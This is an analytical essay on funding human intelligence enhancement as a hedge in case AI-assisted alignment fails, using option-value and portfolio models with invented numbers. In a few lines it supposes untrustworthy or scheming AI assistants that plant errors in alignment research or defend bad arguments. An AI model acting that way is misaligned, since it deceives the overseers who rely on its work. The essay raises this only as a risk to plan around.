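The most relevant slow forecast is Benson-Tilsen's own. In 2023, in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he gave a 3–10% chance that humanity would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within ten to fifteen years, and a median date of around 2075. By AGI he means AI that can work out new things as humanity does and use them to reshape the world. He stressed that he had almost no idea how much more understanding people needed to build it. If AGI means catastrophe, as he thinks it does, a median 52 years away corresponds to an average hazard rate of about 1.3% a year. That is fairly close to the rate at which speed is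 most valuable in his model, so his career makes good sense on his own forecast. For someone who expects AGI in 2027, the same model gives such work almost no value.

### The case against confident short timelines

Benson-Tilsen hasn't changed his mind much since. He accepts that germline enhancement is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within fifteen years. But in the *FAQ* he rejects being very confident that it will, by which he means something like a chance of more than 80%. A constant hazard rate of 10% a year would imply a chance of roughly 80%.

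His main argument is that today's AI gets most of its abilities by copying what people have already worked out and written down, so it is good at whatever humans have left plenty of examples of. It needs far more data than a person to learn something, and he thinks it is much worse at coming up with good new concepts. On this view, recent progress has been rapid because there was so much to copy, and it isn't evidence that anybody has found the ideas needed for a mind that thinks things out for itself.

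Demski accepted some of this in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* and agreed that human data would limit a system trained only to imitate. But developers have already changed their methods twice, first by training models on human judgements of their answers and then by letting them practise on problems whose answers a program can check. Each change raised the limit, and he expected more such changes. He also pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, whose participants train language models on about as much text as a child encounters. Their models reached the level of GPT-2 with some design changes and more passes through the same data. That suggests AI doesn't inherently need so much data, though GPT-2 was a weak model from 2019, far less capable than a human scientist.

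Benson-Tilsen also argues that AI mostly speeds up coding, and that a shortage of coding isn't what holds back the most important research. The strongest evidence against him is METR's report, which credits AI with most of Anthropic's speed-up. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how hard METR looked for the kind he has in mind. He could also reply that a company can double the pace of its current research and still be missing an idea.

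He argues that enhancement would be worth working on even if AGI were probably close. At an annual hazard rate of 5%, saving the world in year 40 instead of year 50 lowers the risk by about five percentage points, and at 10% by about one. He calls 10% extremely aggressive, but the forecasts of November 2026 are well above it. At 20%, saving the world ten years earlier lowers the risk by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, and at 50% by a negligible amount.

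But a constant rate is misleading for such forecasters because it leaves out the chance that they are wrong. A forecaster might be 80% sure of a hazard rate of 50% but think there is a 20% chance that AI will run into a serious obstacle, leaving a rate of 2%. For her, having the method in year 5 instead of year 10 is worth about 0.008, nearly twice what it is worth to someone certain of a 10% rate, even though she expects the catastrophe much sooner. Almost all of the value comes from the possibility that her main forecast is wrong, just as it came from the possibility of a halt in the earlier example.

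Benson-Tilsen describes this way of thinking with a phrase from card games, "play to your outs". A player who is losing badly should assume the next card will be one of the few that could still win, and prepare for it. He thinks hardly anything will help if AGI is five years away, unless alignment is easy, so people should do more to prepare for the worlds where it takes longer. Someone who expects AI-assisted alignment to have a fair chance sees more outs than he does, including several in the next five years. They could agree on every hazard rate and still disagree about how much effort should go to worlds that last until 2050.

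## What small, early funding buys

A funder preparing for worlds that last until 2050 can pay for slow early research now and decide about the expensive part later, when it is clearer whether AI-assisted alignment is failing and whether governments will halt AI. This is like buying an option in finance, where someone pays a little now for the right to make a bigger purchase later. The value of keeping that choice open is called option value.

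### Who pays now

The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises donors on grants, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. In 2026, it ran a round on "human self-enhancement and empowerment" and expected to distribute $2–4 million, a tenth of the $20–40 million it planned for all its rounds. Climate change and animal welfare had rounds of the same size. The fund expected to announce its choices by the end of November, but no list of grants had appeared by early December.

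The total may exceed $4 million, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund often gives more than it predicts. It recommended $34.33 million in 2025 after estimating $10–20 million, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. In a special 2024 round on building safeguards into AI chips, it gave $4.1 million after estimating $1–4 million, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Even so, the sum is modest by AI safety standards. In 2025, the fund recommended just over $2 million for the AI Futures Project alone.

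The fund argues that AI could replace the human species if people aren't careful. It also argues that the world has an enormous demand for intelligence, and that enhancement would give humans another way to keep pace with AI "both economically and ecologically". Keeping pace is a weak reason to fund the germline route, since AI companies release better models every few months. The hedge is less demanding, because enhanced people would only need to be good enough at alignment research, in a world where AI development has slowed or stopped.

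The round also covers much more than intelligence. The fund's examples of self-enhancement begin with clothing, wheels, antibiotics, paper and eyeglasses. It invites both technical research and philosophical work on how people should use such technologies, so some of the money may go to projects that would never produce an alignment researcher. Benson-Tilsen is one of several people who recommend grants in the round, but he doesn't have the final say. He wants ambitious science aimed at strong enhancement, but writes, as TsviBT, that a fair chance of a small, real gain could also be worth funding.

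His own Berkeley Genomics Project operates on far less. Benson-Tilsen's account on Manifund, a website where donors support individual projects, lists donations of $106,502 over about ten months to early 2026, including one gift of $75,000. Donors can also give by another route, so the full budget may be larger. The money pays for his salary, contractors and events, including a 2025 summit with more than 100 participants. The project has two staff, neither trained as a biologist, and says that donors have covered the minimum it needs to continue. With further donations it hopes, among other things, to start paying the other founder, Rachel Reid.

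Private investors spend much more, for their own reasons. The embryo-editing company Preventive has raised $30 million, at least seven times what the fund planned for its whole round. Venture investment in American reproductive technology had reached $496 million a year by 2022.

Little of this reaches research that is too ambitious for a university and too early for a company. In *Projects that might help accelerate strong reprogenetics* (2026), Benson-Tilsen explains why funders stay away. Governments restrict what scientists may do with public money and have recently cut it. Venture investors worry about regulation or think the science is too far from a product. Charities fear bad publicity. Universities and companies also neglect things that everyone would use but nobody would profit from, such as shared datasets and cell lines.

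Charitable money may soon be easier to find. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a new donor platform whose first round should give away about $20 million. He also expects a lot of new money from people who can sell their shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If he is right, a funder in 2031 may have far more money than one today, but she won't be able to make up for five years in which nobody did the research.

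### A choice in two stages

An example with invented numbers shows what those five years could be worth. A full enhancement programme costs $1 billion, after five years of preparatory research at $4 million a year, the top of the range that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave for its round. In five years, the funder will learn whether governments have begun a lasting halt on AI, which has a 10% chance. The programme is worth nothing without a halt, because enhanced researchers would arrive too late. If there is a halt, a programme she funded in full today would be worth $6 billion to her, less $500 million for each year of delay.

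The preparatory research takes about five years regardless of funding, so paying for the whole programme now would bring it forward by only a year compared with paying for the research alone. Waiting for news about AI-assisted alignment before starting the research would delay the programme by five years.

| Policy | Result with a halt (10%) | Result without (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for everything now | +$4,980 million | −$1,020 million | −$420 million |
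| Wait for the news | +$2,480 million | 0 | +$248 million |
| Pay for the research now, then decide | +$4,480 million | −$20 million | +$430 million |

Paying for the research now is about $180 million better than waiting. A short formula gives nearly the same answer:

gain from starting early ≈ chance of a halt × chance that nobody else does the work × years saved × value of a year − cost

In the example, that is 0.1 × 1 × 4 × $500 million − $20 million, or $180 million. This assumes the work won't get done unless this funder pays for it. The early research is worth funding if the chance of a halt is above about 1%. Paying for everything at once is the best policy only if that chance is above two thirds.

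Rafe Kennedy gave $7,000 to Benson-Tilsen's project for similar reasons. In a comment on Manifund's *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, he says the best hope is to stop developing AI for a long while. He guesses that making the world safe would still be urgent during a pause, and that "we'll be glad for starting earlier".

The advantage of starting early in this example comes mostly from two features. First, the uncertainty resolves before the funder has to risk the billion. This is realistic, since by 2031 everyone will know whether the forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 were right. Second, spending more later can't speed up the preparatory steps, because cells have to divide, animals have to grow up and scientists have to train. If $1 billion could do in six months what $4 million a year does in five years, starting early would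 have almost no advantage.

Early research may also show that a method can't work. If there were an even chance of this, and the programme were worth correspondingly more when it did work, the funder would avoid wasting $1 billion in half of the cases where a halt occurs, saving $50 million on average across all cases. But a funder who waits could run the same experiments before committing, so this is mainly a reason not to pay for everything at once.

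The option to scale up is worthless if no time remains once people learn that AI-assisted alignment has failed. A ten-year halt would be too short for the germline route, however well prepared the programme was. The option is also no use if the failure goes undetected, because nobody would decide to scale up.

Private firms can make early funding pointless too. If there is an 80% chance that companies will do the same preparatory work on the same schedule, the gain in the example falls from $180 million to $20 million, and at 90% it disappears. The time saved matters just as much. Spending $20 million wouldn't be worthwhile if it brought the programme forward by less than five months. Benson-Tilsen himself says that an outsider will find it hard to speed up this field, because most of the sciences involved already have large budgets. To get the $180 million gain, a funder therefore has to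 find useful work that others aren't going to fund.

Somebody also has to be willing to pay the $1 billion. Benson-Tilsen writes that his project could fail if there isn't much philanthropic money available and companies can't reach the goal by selling products along the way. A small fund that buys the option is relying on a government or a much richer donor to use it.

### Which projects early money should buy

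Benson-Tilsen lists dozens of projects and judges them mostly by how much they would speed up strong enhancement. For a hedge, it also matters whether a richer funder could do the work just as fast later and whether someone else will do it anyway. The judgements in this table are rough.

| Project | Could later money hurry it? | Will others do it anyway? | Case for early money |
|---|---|---|---|
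| Tests that detect real gains in thinking | No | Probably not | Strong |
| Limiting DNA damage in cultured cells | Partly | Partly | Strong |
| Handling and selecting chromosomes | Partly | Rarely | Strong |
| Making eggs and sperm from stem cells | Partly | Yes, several companies | Weak |
| Delivering gene editors to the adult brain | Partly | Yes, to treat disease | Weak |
| Measuring how much edits would help an adult | No | Probably not | Strong |
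| Roadmaps | Yes | Rarely | One per method |
| Law and safety standards | No | Partly | Strong, but risky |

Benson-Tilsen's post on the round has only one line on better intelligence tests, which probably deserve more. A good test should distinguish real gains from the effects of practice. It should also predict who will go on to solve hard problems, which takes years to check. Benson-Tilsen is interested in whether anyone could define and measure traits such as wisdom, good judgement and integrity, and predict them from genes. The tests would be useful even if AI-assisted alignment went fairly well, because a laboratory could use them to choose its human reviewers.

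In stem-cell work, early money is best spent on experiments that could rule a method out. Most strong germline methods require cells to grow in a dish for months, and the cells pick up at least one small mutation, probably three or more, each time they divide. Benson-Tilsen estimates that a 20-year-old man's sperm carries a couple of dozen new mutations, and a 70-year-old's well over a hundred. Cells that have spent several months in a dish might have hundreds. He asks whether anyone could keep a population of stem cells within 50 mutations of the original genome indefinitely. If nobody can, a funder should know that before spending $1 billion on methods that depend on it.

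Chromosome selection might avoid much of the problem, because it may not need months of growth. Its difficulties are mechanical, such as extracting single chromosomes from a cell, identifying them, moving them through channels thinner than a hair without breaking them, and collecting a full set. Benson-Tilsen wants an experiment that would inject 23 separate human chromosomes into an egg to see whether they form a normal nucleus, as the tightly packed chromosomes of a sperm do. Another would try a crude version of chromosome selection in cows, where a laboratory can ignore some of the problems that make human reproduction difficult. It would show whether the whole process can produce large changes in a trait affected by many genes, but the calves would take years to grow up.

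All the large forecasts assume that the effects of genes keep adding up far above the normal range, and statistical work could test this. Benson-Tilsen doesn't think the field urgently needs more genetics in general, but he admits that nobody has confirmed the assumption or shown that children so far above the range would be healthy. He would fund studies of people at the extremes, and he wants independent experts to check companies' genetic scores against data the companies have never seen. These checks are a good use of charitable money because a company has little reason to pay for one that might expose flaws in its product. They would also protect parents from false claims, whatever happened to AI.

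It is less clear whether small, early funding should go to a primate centre for testing new reproductive methods. Monkeys take years to grow up, so nobody could make up for a late start, and Benson-Tilsen says there will be a crucial gap if the existing centre at Oregon Health & Science University closes. But running a centre would probably use up the whole enhancement round, so a small funder might do better to help an existing one stay open.

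The best-known obstacle to enhancing adults through gene editing is delivering the editors to enough brain cells. Companies that want to treat brain diseases have to solve that anyway, and Benson-Tilsen says he doesn't know how to speed them up. But nobody treating a disease needs to know how much a healthy adult would gain from edits whose effects may depend on a developing brain. Studying that question in animals and existing data costs less than solving delivery in people, and the answer could change where most of the money goes.

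Brain implants have a similar gap. Neuralink has a commercial reason to increase the number of connections, but it is unclear which connections would help someone solve harder problems. Benson-Tilsen points out that evolution has devoted much of the brain's resources to long-distance wiring, so adding more might help. A few good neuroscientists could analyze the question cheaply, although a later funder could commission that work just as easily.

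A roadmap explains how a method would work, what stands in its way, and which experiments should come first. A team could write one in a year, so a funder doesn't need to build up a supply in advance. She does need one for each serious method at the start, to avoid spending five years on the wrong experiments, but later versions can wait until there are results to include. She should also ask a sceptic to review each roadmap, because the field is so small that the person who drew up the list of projects also runs one of the few organisations working on them.

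The law may take longest to change, and no amount of money would guarantee that Congress dropped its rider on embryo editing in the first year of a halt. Benson-Tilsen suspects that most social questions will be hard to study productively until the technologies are closer, and his project says it can't do much about regulation directly. But he wants experts to draft safety standards, which would show scientists what they have to prove and investors that approval is possible. Funding standards first seems better than funding a campaign for repeal, which could annoy the public and leave the law stricter than before. Standards would be useful under almost any law and wouldn't require voters to accept anything yet.

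### When to spend more, and when to stop

The thresholds in the example suggest that the funder should start paying for the full programme if the chance of a lasting halt rises above two thirds, without waiting for a treaty to take effect. Serious negotiations between the United States and China over enforceable limits on training might be enough to raise the chance that high, but a voluntary accord and a hotline for incidents are not.

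The length of the halt matters as much as its likelihood. A thirty-year agreement that also restricted research into better training methods would justify a large germline programme. A ten-year pause wouldn't, unless governments seemed very likely to renew it. It might still justify more work on adult methods and on the law. If AI-assisted alignment failed in public but the leading companies kept going, money would probably do more good spent on getting a halt than on enhancement.

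Some laboratory results should also raise spending. The most important would be keeping human cells healthy and nearly free of new mutations through months of engineering, or assembling an undamaged set of chromosomes from several different cells. Either would remove one of the main reasons to doubt the strong germline methods. For adults, the most important unknown is how much of a gene's effect remains once the brain has developed. Denecke and Korpan assumed half, and good animal evidence for a figure near that would justify moving money from the germline route to the adult one.

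Benson-Tilsen wrote in a Manifund comment that he sees a substantial chance that nobody manages to slow AI down but AGI turns out to be hard to build. Enhancement could help in that case too, but no single event would show a funder that this was happening. The best sign would be a series of missed forecasts. If 2031 arrived without a superhuman AI researcher and progress had clearly slowed, the funder should increase spending gradually, without waiting for a treaty.

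If such a researcher arrived in 2027 or 2028 and no halt followed, the funder should stop paying for the germline route, because children born through it could no longer grow up in time. She should also spend less if AI systems began producing conceptual alignment research that held up when people carefully searched it for planted and natural errors, since the main plan would then need less insurance. When a company takes on one of her projects and publishes the results, she can move that money elsewhere. If the company keeps the work secret, she may still need to pay for a public version.

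A project is hard to stop once people's salaries depend on it, so the funder should agree on the conditions for stopping before she makes the first grant. Benson-Tilsen's fundraising page lists several ways the work could fail, including AGI coming too soon and strong germline methods proving infeasible in the next 5 to 20 years. The grant agreement could attach dates to these. For example, funding for long-term cell culture could end in 2031 unless an independent laboratory has kept engineered stem cells within 50 mutations of the original genome for six months.

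## How enhancement could backfire, and what else pays in the same worlds

Even if a funder chooses good projects and stops the bad ones on time, enhancement could bring the world closer to catastrophe, because enhanced people might spend their careers building AI. Several people raised this worry with Benson-Tilsen, who collected every reason he could think of for expecting enhancement to raise the risk from AI in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He says many of them are untrue or overstated as he puts them, but some give him "real pause". He also assumes that anyone who wants enhancement can have it, so its defenders can't promise that only kind and careful people will get it.

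### Smarter people building AI

Enhancement helps most with work where the main obstacle is coming up with difficult ideas, such as the search for new approaches to AI. Regulation mostly faces other obstacles. Persuading lawmakers takes legwork, and busy people then need time to think the danger through. Nearly all of those people will be unenhanced adults.

Alignment is short of ideas too, but Benson-Tilsen thinks it would benefit less from extra brainpower than capabilities research would. Someone who invents a training method can combine it with many existing designs and immediately see what works, so many people can work in parallel. Progress in alignment often means learning why a whole class of solutions must fail, and newcomers have to absorb most of those lessons before they can contribute. The work also takes patience, humility and a habit of looking for flaws in one's own reasoning,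 which correlate less with IQ than technical skill does.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that someone solves alignment, a 1% chance that governments agree on a permanent ban, and a 2% chance of catastrophe. Whichever comes first settles the matter, so the chance of a good outcome is

(1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 2) = 50%

If enhancement doubles the speed of alignment research and of AI development but leaves politics alone, the chance becomes

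(2 + 1) / (2 + 1 + 4) ≈ 43%

Helping both kinds of research equally makes things worse, because it leaves governments less time to agree. Alignment research would have to go three times as fast just to get back to 50%.

A halt would only partly change these numbers, because blue-sky research is harder for inspectors to detect than a large data centre. It needs only ordinary computers and people to talk to. In the earlier example, a training cap lasted 72 years if training methods improved by a factor of 1.1 a year. If enhanced researchers arrived in year 25 and raised the yearly factor to 1.2, the cap would fail in about year 50.

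Benson-Tilsen replies on his blog, tsvibt, that good outcomes are smaller targets than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Extra ability should therefore favour alignment, especially if alignment has to work the first time.

This fits badly with his own point that alignment makes poor use of brainpower, but the two may be compatible. He thinks alignment gains mainly from having more extremely able people, while AI development also gains from having more fairly clever ones. If so, strong enhancement could lower the risk while weak enhancement raised it. Adding five IQ points to many children would produce many good engineers but hardly anyone able to solve alignment. This possibility is awkward for a funder who prefers modest enhancement because modestly enhanced people would be easier to trust.

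Career choices are the best available evidence on whether enhanced people would work on AI capabilities or safety. Benson-Tilsen notes that money and status still draw people to AI companies even though warnings about AI are now common, so enhanced children might make the same choice. Researchers could follow mathematics olympiad medallists and compare how many join teams that make AI more capable with how many work on safety. If the ratio of capabilities to safety work were higher among the most able medallists, that would count against even strong enhancement.

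One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* thinks we already have evidence of how highly intelligent people respond to AI risk. The commenter estimated that 11 million people have IQs above 145 and that almost none of them is trying to reduce the risk. (Later estimates in the thread ranged from 1 million to 7.5 million people.) The commenter added that these people might never have thought about AI ten years ago, but that this is no longer a good explanation for their inaction. Benson-Tilsen called this a good question and said he was still thinking it through. He expects to conclude that enhancement is still very valuable, but that good parenting and a sane intellectual culture for the children are too.

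### Power, and a weaker halt

The first large group of enhanced people might form a close community that shares the same mistakes and trusts its own judgement too much. Other people might also trust it too much and let its members build AI that they would forbid anyone else to build. Benson-Tilsen adds that parents who use a controversial technology may be unusually willing to ignore rules, and may raise children like themselves.

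His answer is wide access, which would also strengthen the majority that enforces the rules, whereas a technology that only a few people have can help them escape those rules. In *New cause area*, a discussion he started on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2026, he adds that enhanced children would differ so much from one another that no clear line would separate them from everyone else.

Wide access would take time, though. He agrees that rich people would benefit first, and the hedge depends more on the earliest enhanced people than on those born later. Part of the worry can be tested now, because companies already sell embryo screening. A survey could compare parents who screen for intelligence with other IVF patients by asking both groups which rules they would break.

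A commenter on the same post wants funders to subsidise enhancement only for people who also accept a voluntary moral improvement, such as greater empathy. The commenter admits that somebody would have to define "improvement". Benson-Tilsen is wary of selecting for personality, because researchers measure personality poorly and a government could more easily abuse this kind of selection.

Enhancement could also weaken a halt before any enhanced child was born. Countries might quarrel over enhancement when they should be negotiating limits on AI. AI companies might hurry because they feared enhanced people would replace or stop them. A government that defied international pressure over enhancement might defy limits on AI too.

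One critic on the Forum doubts Benson-Tilsen's hope that enhancement would weaken the case for risky AI. The critic argues that companies build AI because they think they can and expect it to be cheaper, easier to control and available much sooner than any genius. I would be surprised if enhancement changed those motives much while it remained decades away. There is little evidence on defiant governments. The United States allows clinics to screen embryos for intelligence and China doesn't, yet neither supports a halt on AI.

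### Would making people less intelligent help?

Benson-Tilsen uses the reversal test to try to shift the burden of proof onto people with worries like these. Bostrom and Ord proposed the test in *The Reversal Test* (2006) to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers. Among those with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among those with the less reliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% preferred the reliable one.

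Under Bostrom and Ord's test, anyone who opposes both raising and lowering intelligence has to explain why the present level is about the best. They acknowledge that such an explanation may exist, in a passage quoted on the LessWrong page *reversal test*. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that they overlooked one way to give this explanation and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they thought.

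One good explanation for the risk from AI is that humanity is able to build superintelligence but not to control it. A slightly less able humanity might never have invented the computer, and would then have faced no risk from AI. So less intelligence might once have been safer. That is much harder to argue today, because the AI companies, their chips and their methods already exist, and a sudden loss of ability would mostly hurt the people trying to control them.

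Benson-Tilsen himself offers another explanation. Laws and habits have adapted to people as they are, so a fast change in either direction could disrupt them, including whatever ability they have to restrain dangerous technology. This is a reason to enhance people slowly, but delay makes enhancement less likely to work as a hedge.

The test also treats intelligence as a single quantity, but enhancement might raise IQ without raising wisdom. Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. Taking away some of that strength would make everybody safer, so in this case the answer to the reversed question is yes.

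He replies that wisdom is a difficult mental skill and would probably improve with brainpower. He also doubts that some critics are sincere, because if they really believed that society uses ability for bad ends, he says, they would be working to fix society. But a person can reasonably object to making a fault more dangerous without knowing how to fix it. The reversal test makes it harder to dismiss enhancement out of hand, but a funder can't use it to predict whether enhanced people would mostly build AI or mostly make it safe.

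### Eugenics, harmed children and inequality

A reader of Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* argues that society has tried this before. The eugenicists of liberal countries also meant well, the reader says, but their theory promised too much, was unsound in its details and played to people's prejudices. Benson-Tilsen answers that eugenics was an ideology in which somebody in power decided which traits were good, whereas he wants parents to decide. His plan also includes rules against pressuring parents and independent checks on companies' claims. A critic on the Forum points out that he won't be in charge. Once the technology exists, the critic says, in democracies voters will decide how to use it, and elsewhere "a handful of scumbags" will.

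His answer is harder to give when enhancement is meant as a hedge, because people outside the family then want these children to exist for a reason. Benson-Tilsen sees the difficulty and describes a "motivational firewall". He works on enhancement to reduce the risk from AI, but what he works towards has to be good for parents and children in its own right. A programme would deserve much of the criticism if it didn't keep to this, but keeping to it would mean not pushing anybody into alignment research, which would reduce the programme's value as a hedge.

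Some people hold that it is wrong to create a child for a purpose, or to shape her in ways she can't consent to. Estimates of lives saved don't address these objections, and Bostrom and Ord deliberately leave such constraints out of their argument. A commenter on the *FAQ* prefers enhancing adults because adults can consent. Benson-Tilsen replies that parents already make many choices for their future children, and that children who later feel wronged should say so to guide other parents, but speaking up would not help those children themselves.

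The first children would also bear the medical risk. The reader who raised eugenics says that scientists have evidence only of small, local genetic effects, and that measuring their combined effect would take decades. Benson-Tilsen would like parents to be able to choose an expected IQ of about 175, five standard deviations above the mean. The study he cites for steady, additive effects supports them only up to about two standard deviations. He accepts that pushing any trait too far is dangerous and would stop at several standard deviations. Another commenter suspects that some of the variants raise intelligence by making people less happy. Against this, Benson-Tilsen says that higher IQ mostly goes with fewer psychiatric conditions, with autism as an exception, but that evidence comes from people within the normal range.

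The critic who said he won't be in charge illustrates the risk of inequality by imagining that Bulgarians adopt enhancement and Romanians ban it. Judging from history, the critic thinks Bulgarians would probably come to see Romanians as inferior and treat them accordingly. Another commenter expects dictatorships to impose useful traits on their citizens, and democracies to feel forced to follow. Benson-Tilsen wants the technology to be cheap, widely available and first developed in a liberal democracy. He notes that dictatorships could already force people to screen embryos but, as far as he knows, don't. He concedes that stronger methods would tempt them more.

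Reducing lead exposure is a better option than enhancement for somebody who mainly wants to help the poor. A commenter claims that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that works to remove lead from paint and other products, raises IQ for less than $1 a point. Benson-Tilsen calls that fantastic if true. But removing lead wouldn't produce the exceptionally able people he wants, and it can't raise IQ any further once the lead is gone.

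### The argument on the Effective Altruism Forum

Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with limited money, and many of them fund both AI safety and global health. One of the first replies to *New cause area* came from a commenter who was tired of writing the same comment "every 6 months" and listed earlier threads on the subject, some of them bitter. The commenter wrote that reopening any discussion of eugenics undermines effective altruists' work in poor countries, puts their credibility there at risk, and drives away people from racial groups that suffered oppression and genocide in the name of such ideas. The commenter argued that these harms follow from the history of the subject, even if nobody mentions race.

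Benson-Tilsen replied that he opposes eugenic policies, and that his methods compare people who have a genetic variant with people who don't, whatever their ancestry. He offered to talk to anyone the subject had put off. He suggested that if the movement has already decided against enhancement, it should say so publicly.

His reply deals with whether his proposal is racist, but the critic's point was that the discussion does damage even if the proposal isn't racist. That damage would fall on people who never agreed to the grant. Suppose a foundation that gives away $200 million a year spends $4 million of it on enhancement. If the association made its other grants 2% less effective, the foundation would lose about another $4 million in value. Nobody has measured the effect. A funder could find out part of it by asking partner charities in advance, and could reduce it by paying for enhancement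 through a separate organisation.

### Other investments for the same failures

At least four other investments might also help if AI-assisted alignment fails, which makes these drawbacks matter more. The table's lags for researchers and for AI philosophy are rough guesses.

| Investment | Failures it covers | Lag | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong enhancement | Untrustworthy AI, conceptually weak AI and a halt, if decades remain | 12–60 years | Too slow unless something holds AI back |
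| A longer halt | All three | None once a halt exists | Doesn't solve alignment |
| More unenhanced researchers | All three | 3–7 years | They may not be able enough |
| AI that is better at philosophy | Mainly conceptually weak AI | 1–5 years | Nobody can reliably mark its answers |
| Brain emulation | All three in principle | Probably longer than germline enhancement | Could bring dangerous AI sooner |

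A longer halt helps with every failure that people notice, because fixing any of them takes time. Benson-Tilsen warns in the *FAQ* that a halt without progress towards a lasting solution is like bailing out a leaking boat without patching the hull.

Unenhanced researchers could do some of the patching, and they could start soon enough to catch an error everyone else had missed. Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on alignment, much of it at MIRI, concluded that more resources for alignment hardly help at present. He would rather spend the next dollar on a global ban or on enhancement, a view he calls controversial. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* offers some indirect support. If AI research isn't fully automated until 2045, today's safety community will have about twenty more years to learn and gather resources, but it may lack good ways to spend the money.

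Recruitment looks better than he allows. On the earlier estimates, a programme of 10,000 strongly enhanced children would, on average, give alignment fewer than one person six standard deviations above the mean, and about eight such people are alive now. Persuading one of them to work on alignment would achieve as much as the whole programme, decades sooner. But they are hard to find, and people that able have so far shown little interest.

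Making AI better at philosophy would directly fix AI-assisted alignment if that plan's weakness were conceptual. It would do little about a scheming AI, which would only get better at defending bad arguments. It also requires known correct answers to philosophical questions, which developers don't have. This approach may therefore fail in the same scenarios as the plan it is meant to back up.

Emulated researchers would be fast and easy to copy. Benson-Tilsen thinks emulation would work but would be extremely difficult, slower to develop than germline enhancement, and "very dangerous". One danger, he writes in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, is that developers who could alter and recombine copies of a working brain would probably reach AGI substantially sooner than by today's methods. A halt to AGI development would have to allow emulation but prevent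 this use of it, and inspectors might struggle to tell the two apart.

### A year sooner or a year longer

Benson-Tilsen claims in the *FAQ* that reaching the only way out a year sooner is worth as much as a pause that lasts a year longer. The model in *The benefit of intervening sooner* can test this. In the earlier case of a forty-year halt (a hazard rate of 1%, then 20%), with the method ready in year 5, the researchers have a 32.3% chance of finishing in time. Having the method a year sooner raises that to 36.3%, and extending the halt by a year raises it to 35.9%.

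The two results are always related in the same way, however long the research takes:

P(method a year sooner) = P(halt a year longer) / (1 − *h*)

Here *h* is the hazard rate during the halt. Either change spares the researchers one dangerous year after the halt, but the longer halt also exposes them to one more year at hazard rate *h*. If the halt is perfectly safe, the claim is exactly right. If the halt carries a small risk, enhancing people sooner is slightly better.

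The claim holds only if there is no other solution. In this example, the longer halt is better if the extra year gives unenhanced researchers a chance of a little over 1% of finding a different one. Unlike a longer halt, faster enhancement would also bring forward any harm that enhanced people did.

Equally valuable options can also differ in how hard they are to achieve. In the earlier invented example, early research brought enhancement forward by four years for $20 million, or $5 million a year, which one donor could pay. Extending a halt by a year would need the consent of at least two governments. But a donor who expects a 20% hazard rate and no halt should try to get the halt first, because without it, having the method a year sooner raises the chance of success by about 0.002 percentage points.

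## How much of a budget the hedge justifies

A donor who wants to fund enhancement has to decide how much to give. For AI safety as a whole, the answer is a portfolio weight, the share of the field's total spending that goes to one line of work. To find it, she needs the chance that enhancement makes the future go well when it would otherwise have gone badly, and a comparison with what the same money could do elsewhere. The probabilities below are invented to show how the answer depends on a person's beliefs, and are not estimates.

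### Adding up the failures

For each way the AI plan can fail, the payoff from enhancement is the product of the same five probabilities as before: the chance of that failure, and then the chances that people notice it, that enough time remains, that enhancement works and that enhanced people find a solution. The total is the sum over all the kinds of failure, provided that no future is counted twice. Failures can overlap. For instance, a scandal about untrustworthy AI assistants might lead governments to halt AI. The simplest way to avoid double counting is to classify each future by whatever stopped the AI plan first. A halt that follows a scandal then counts under the scandal, and the separate row for halts covers only those that begin while the AI plan still looks sound. The last probability should also cover only solutions that nobody else would have found, since unenhanced researchers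 can use the extra time too.

Take someone who gives a lasting halt a 10% chance and expects a 20% yearly risk of catastrophe without one. Her table might look like this:

| What stops the AI plan | Chance | Noticed | Lasting halt follows | Enough time under it | Enhancement works | Way out | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy assistants | 20% | 50% | 30% | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0.22% |
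| Weak conceptual work | 20% | 75% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0.14% |
| A halt for other reasons | 4% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0.29% |

The 60% comes from the earlier survival model, assuming a method is ready in year 10 and the yearly risk during the halt is 1%. The table leaves out futures without a halt because the researchers almost never finish in time in them. The way out is less likely in the second row because enhanced researchers would face the same lack of reliable feedback that caused the AI to fail.

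The payoffs add up to 0.65%, or about one future in 150. Nearly half of that comes from the last row, although the failure in that row is only a tenth as likely as the other two combined. The last row contributes so much because a halt has already begun, so nobody has to notice the failure or act on it.

The shortest rule of thumb in *The benefit of intervening sooner* leaves out several of these links. By that rule, saving just four years would lower the risk by 1.3 to 2 percentage points, which is more than the entire benefit in the table.

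### Where the last dollar should go

A budget is well divided when the last dollar spent in each area lowers the risk by the same amount. If the last dollar did more in one area than in another, moving money to the first area would lower the risk further. The best area doesn't get the whole budget, because the first dollars spent in an area usually achieve more than later ones.

Each approach's share of the budget depends on how quickly returns fall. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that in many fields each doubling of resources brings roughly the same benefit, because people solve the easier problems first and the remaining ones take many times more resources. One of his examples is new drug approvals in the United States, which have followed roughly a straight line over time while the resources behind them grew exponentially.

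On this view, going from $10 million to $20 million achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. The last dollar in an area is then worth the gain per doubling divided by the area's total spending, and setting that equal everywhere gives a simple rule:

best share for an area = its gain per doubling / the sum of all areas' gains per doubling

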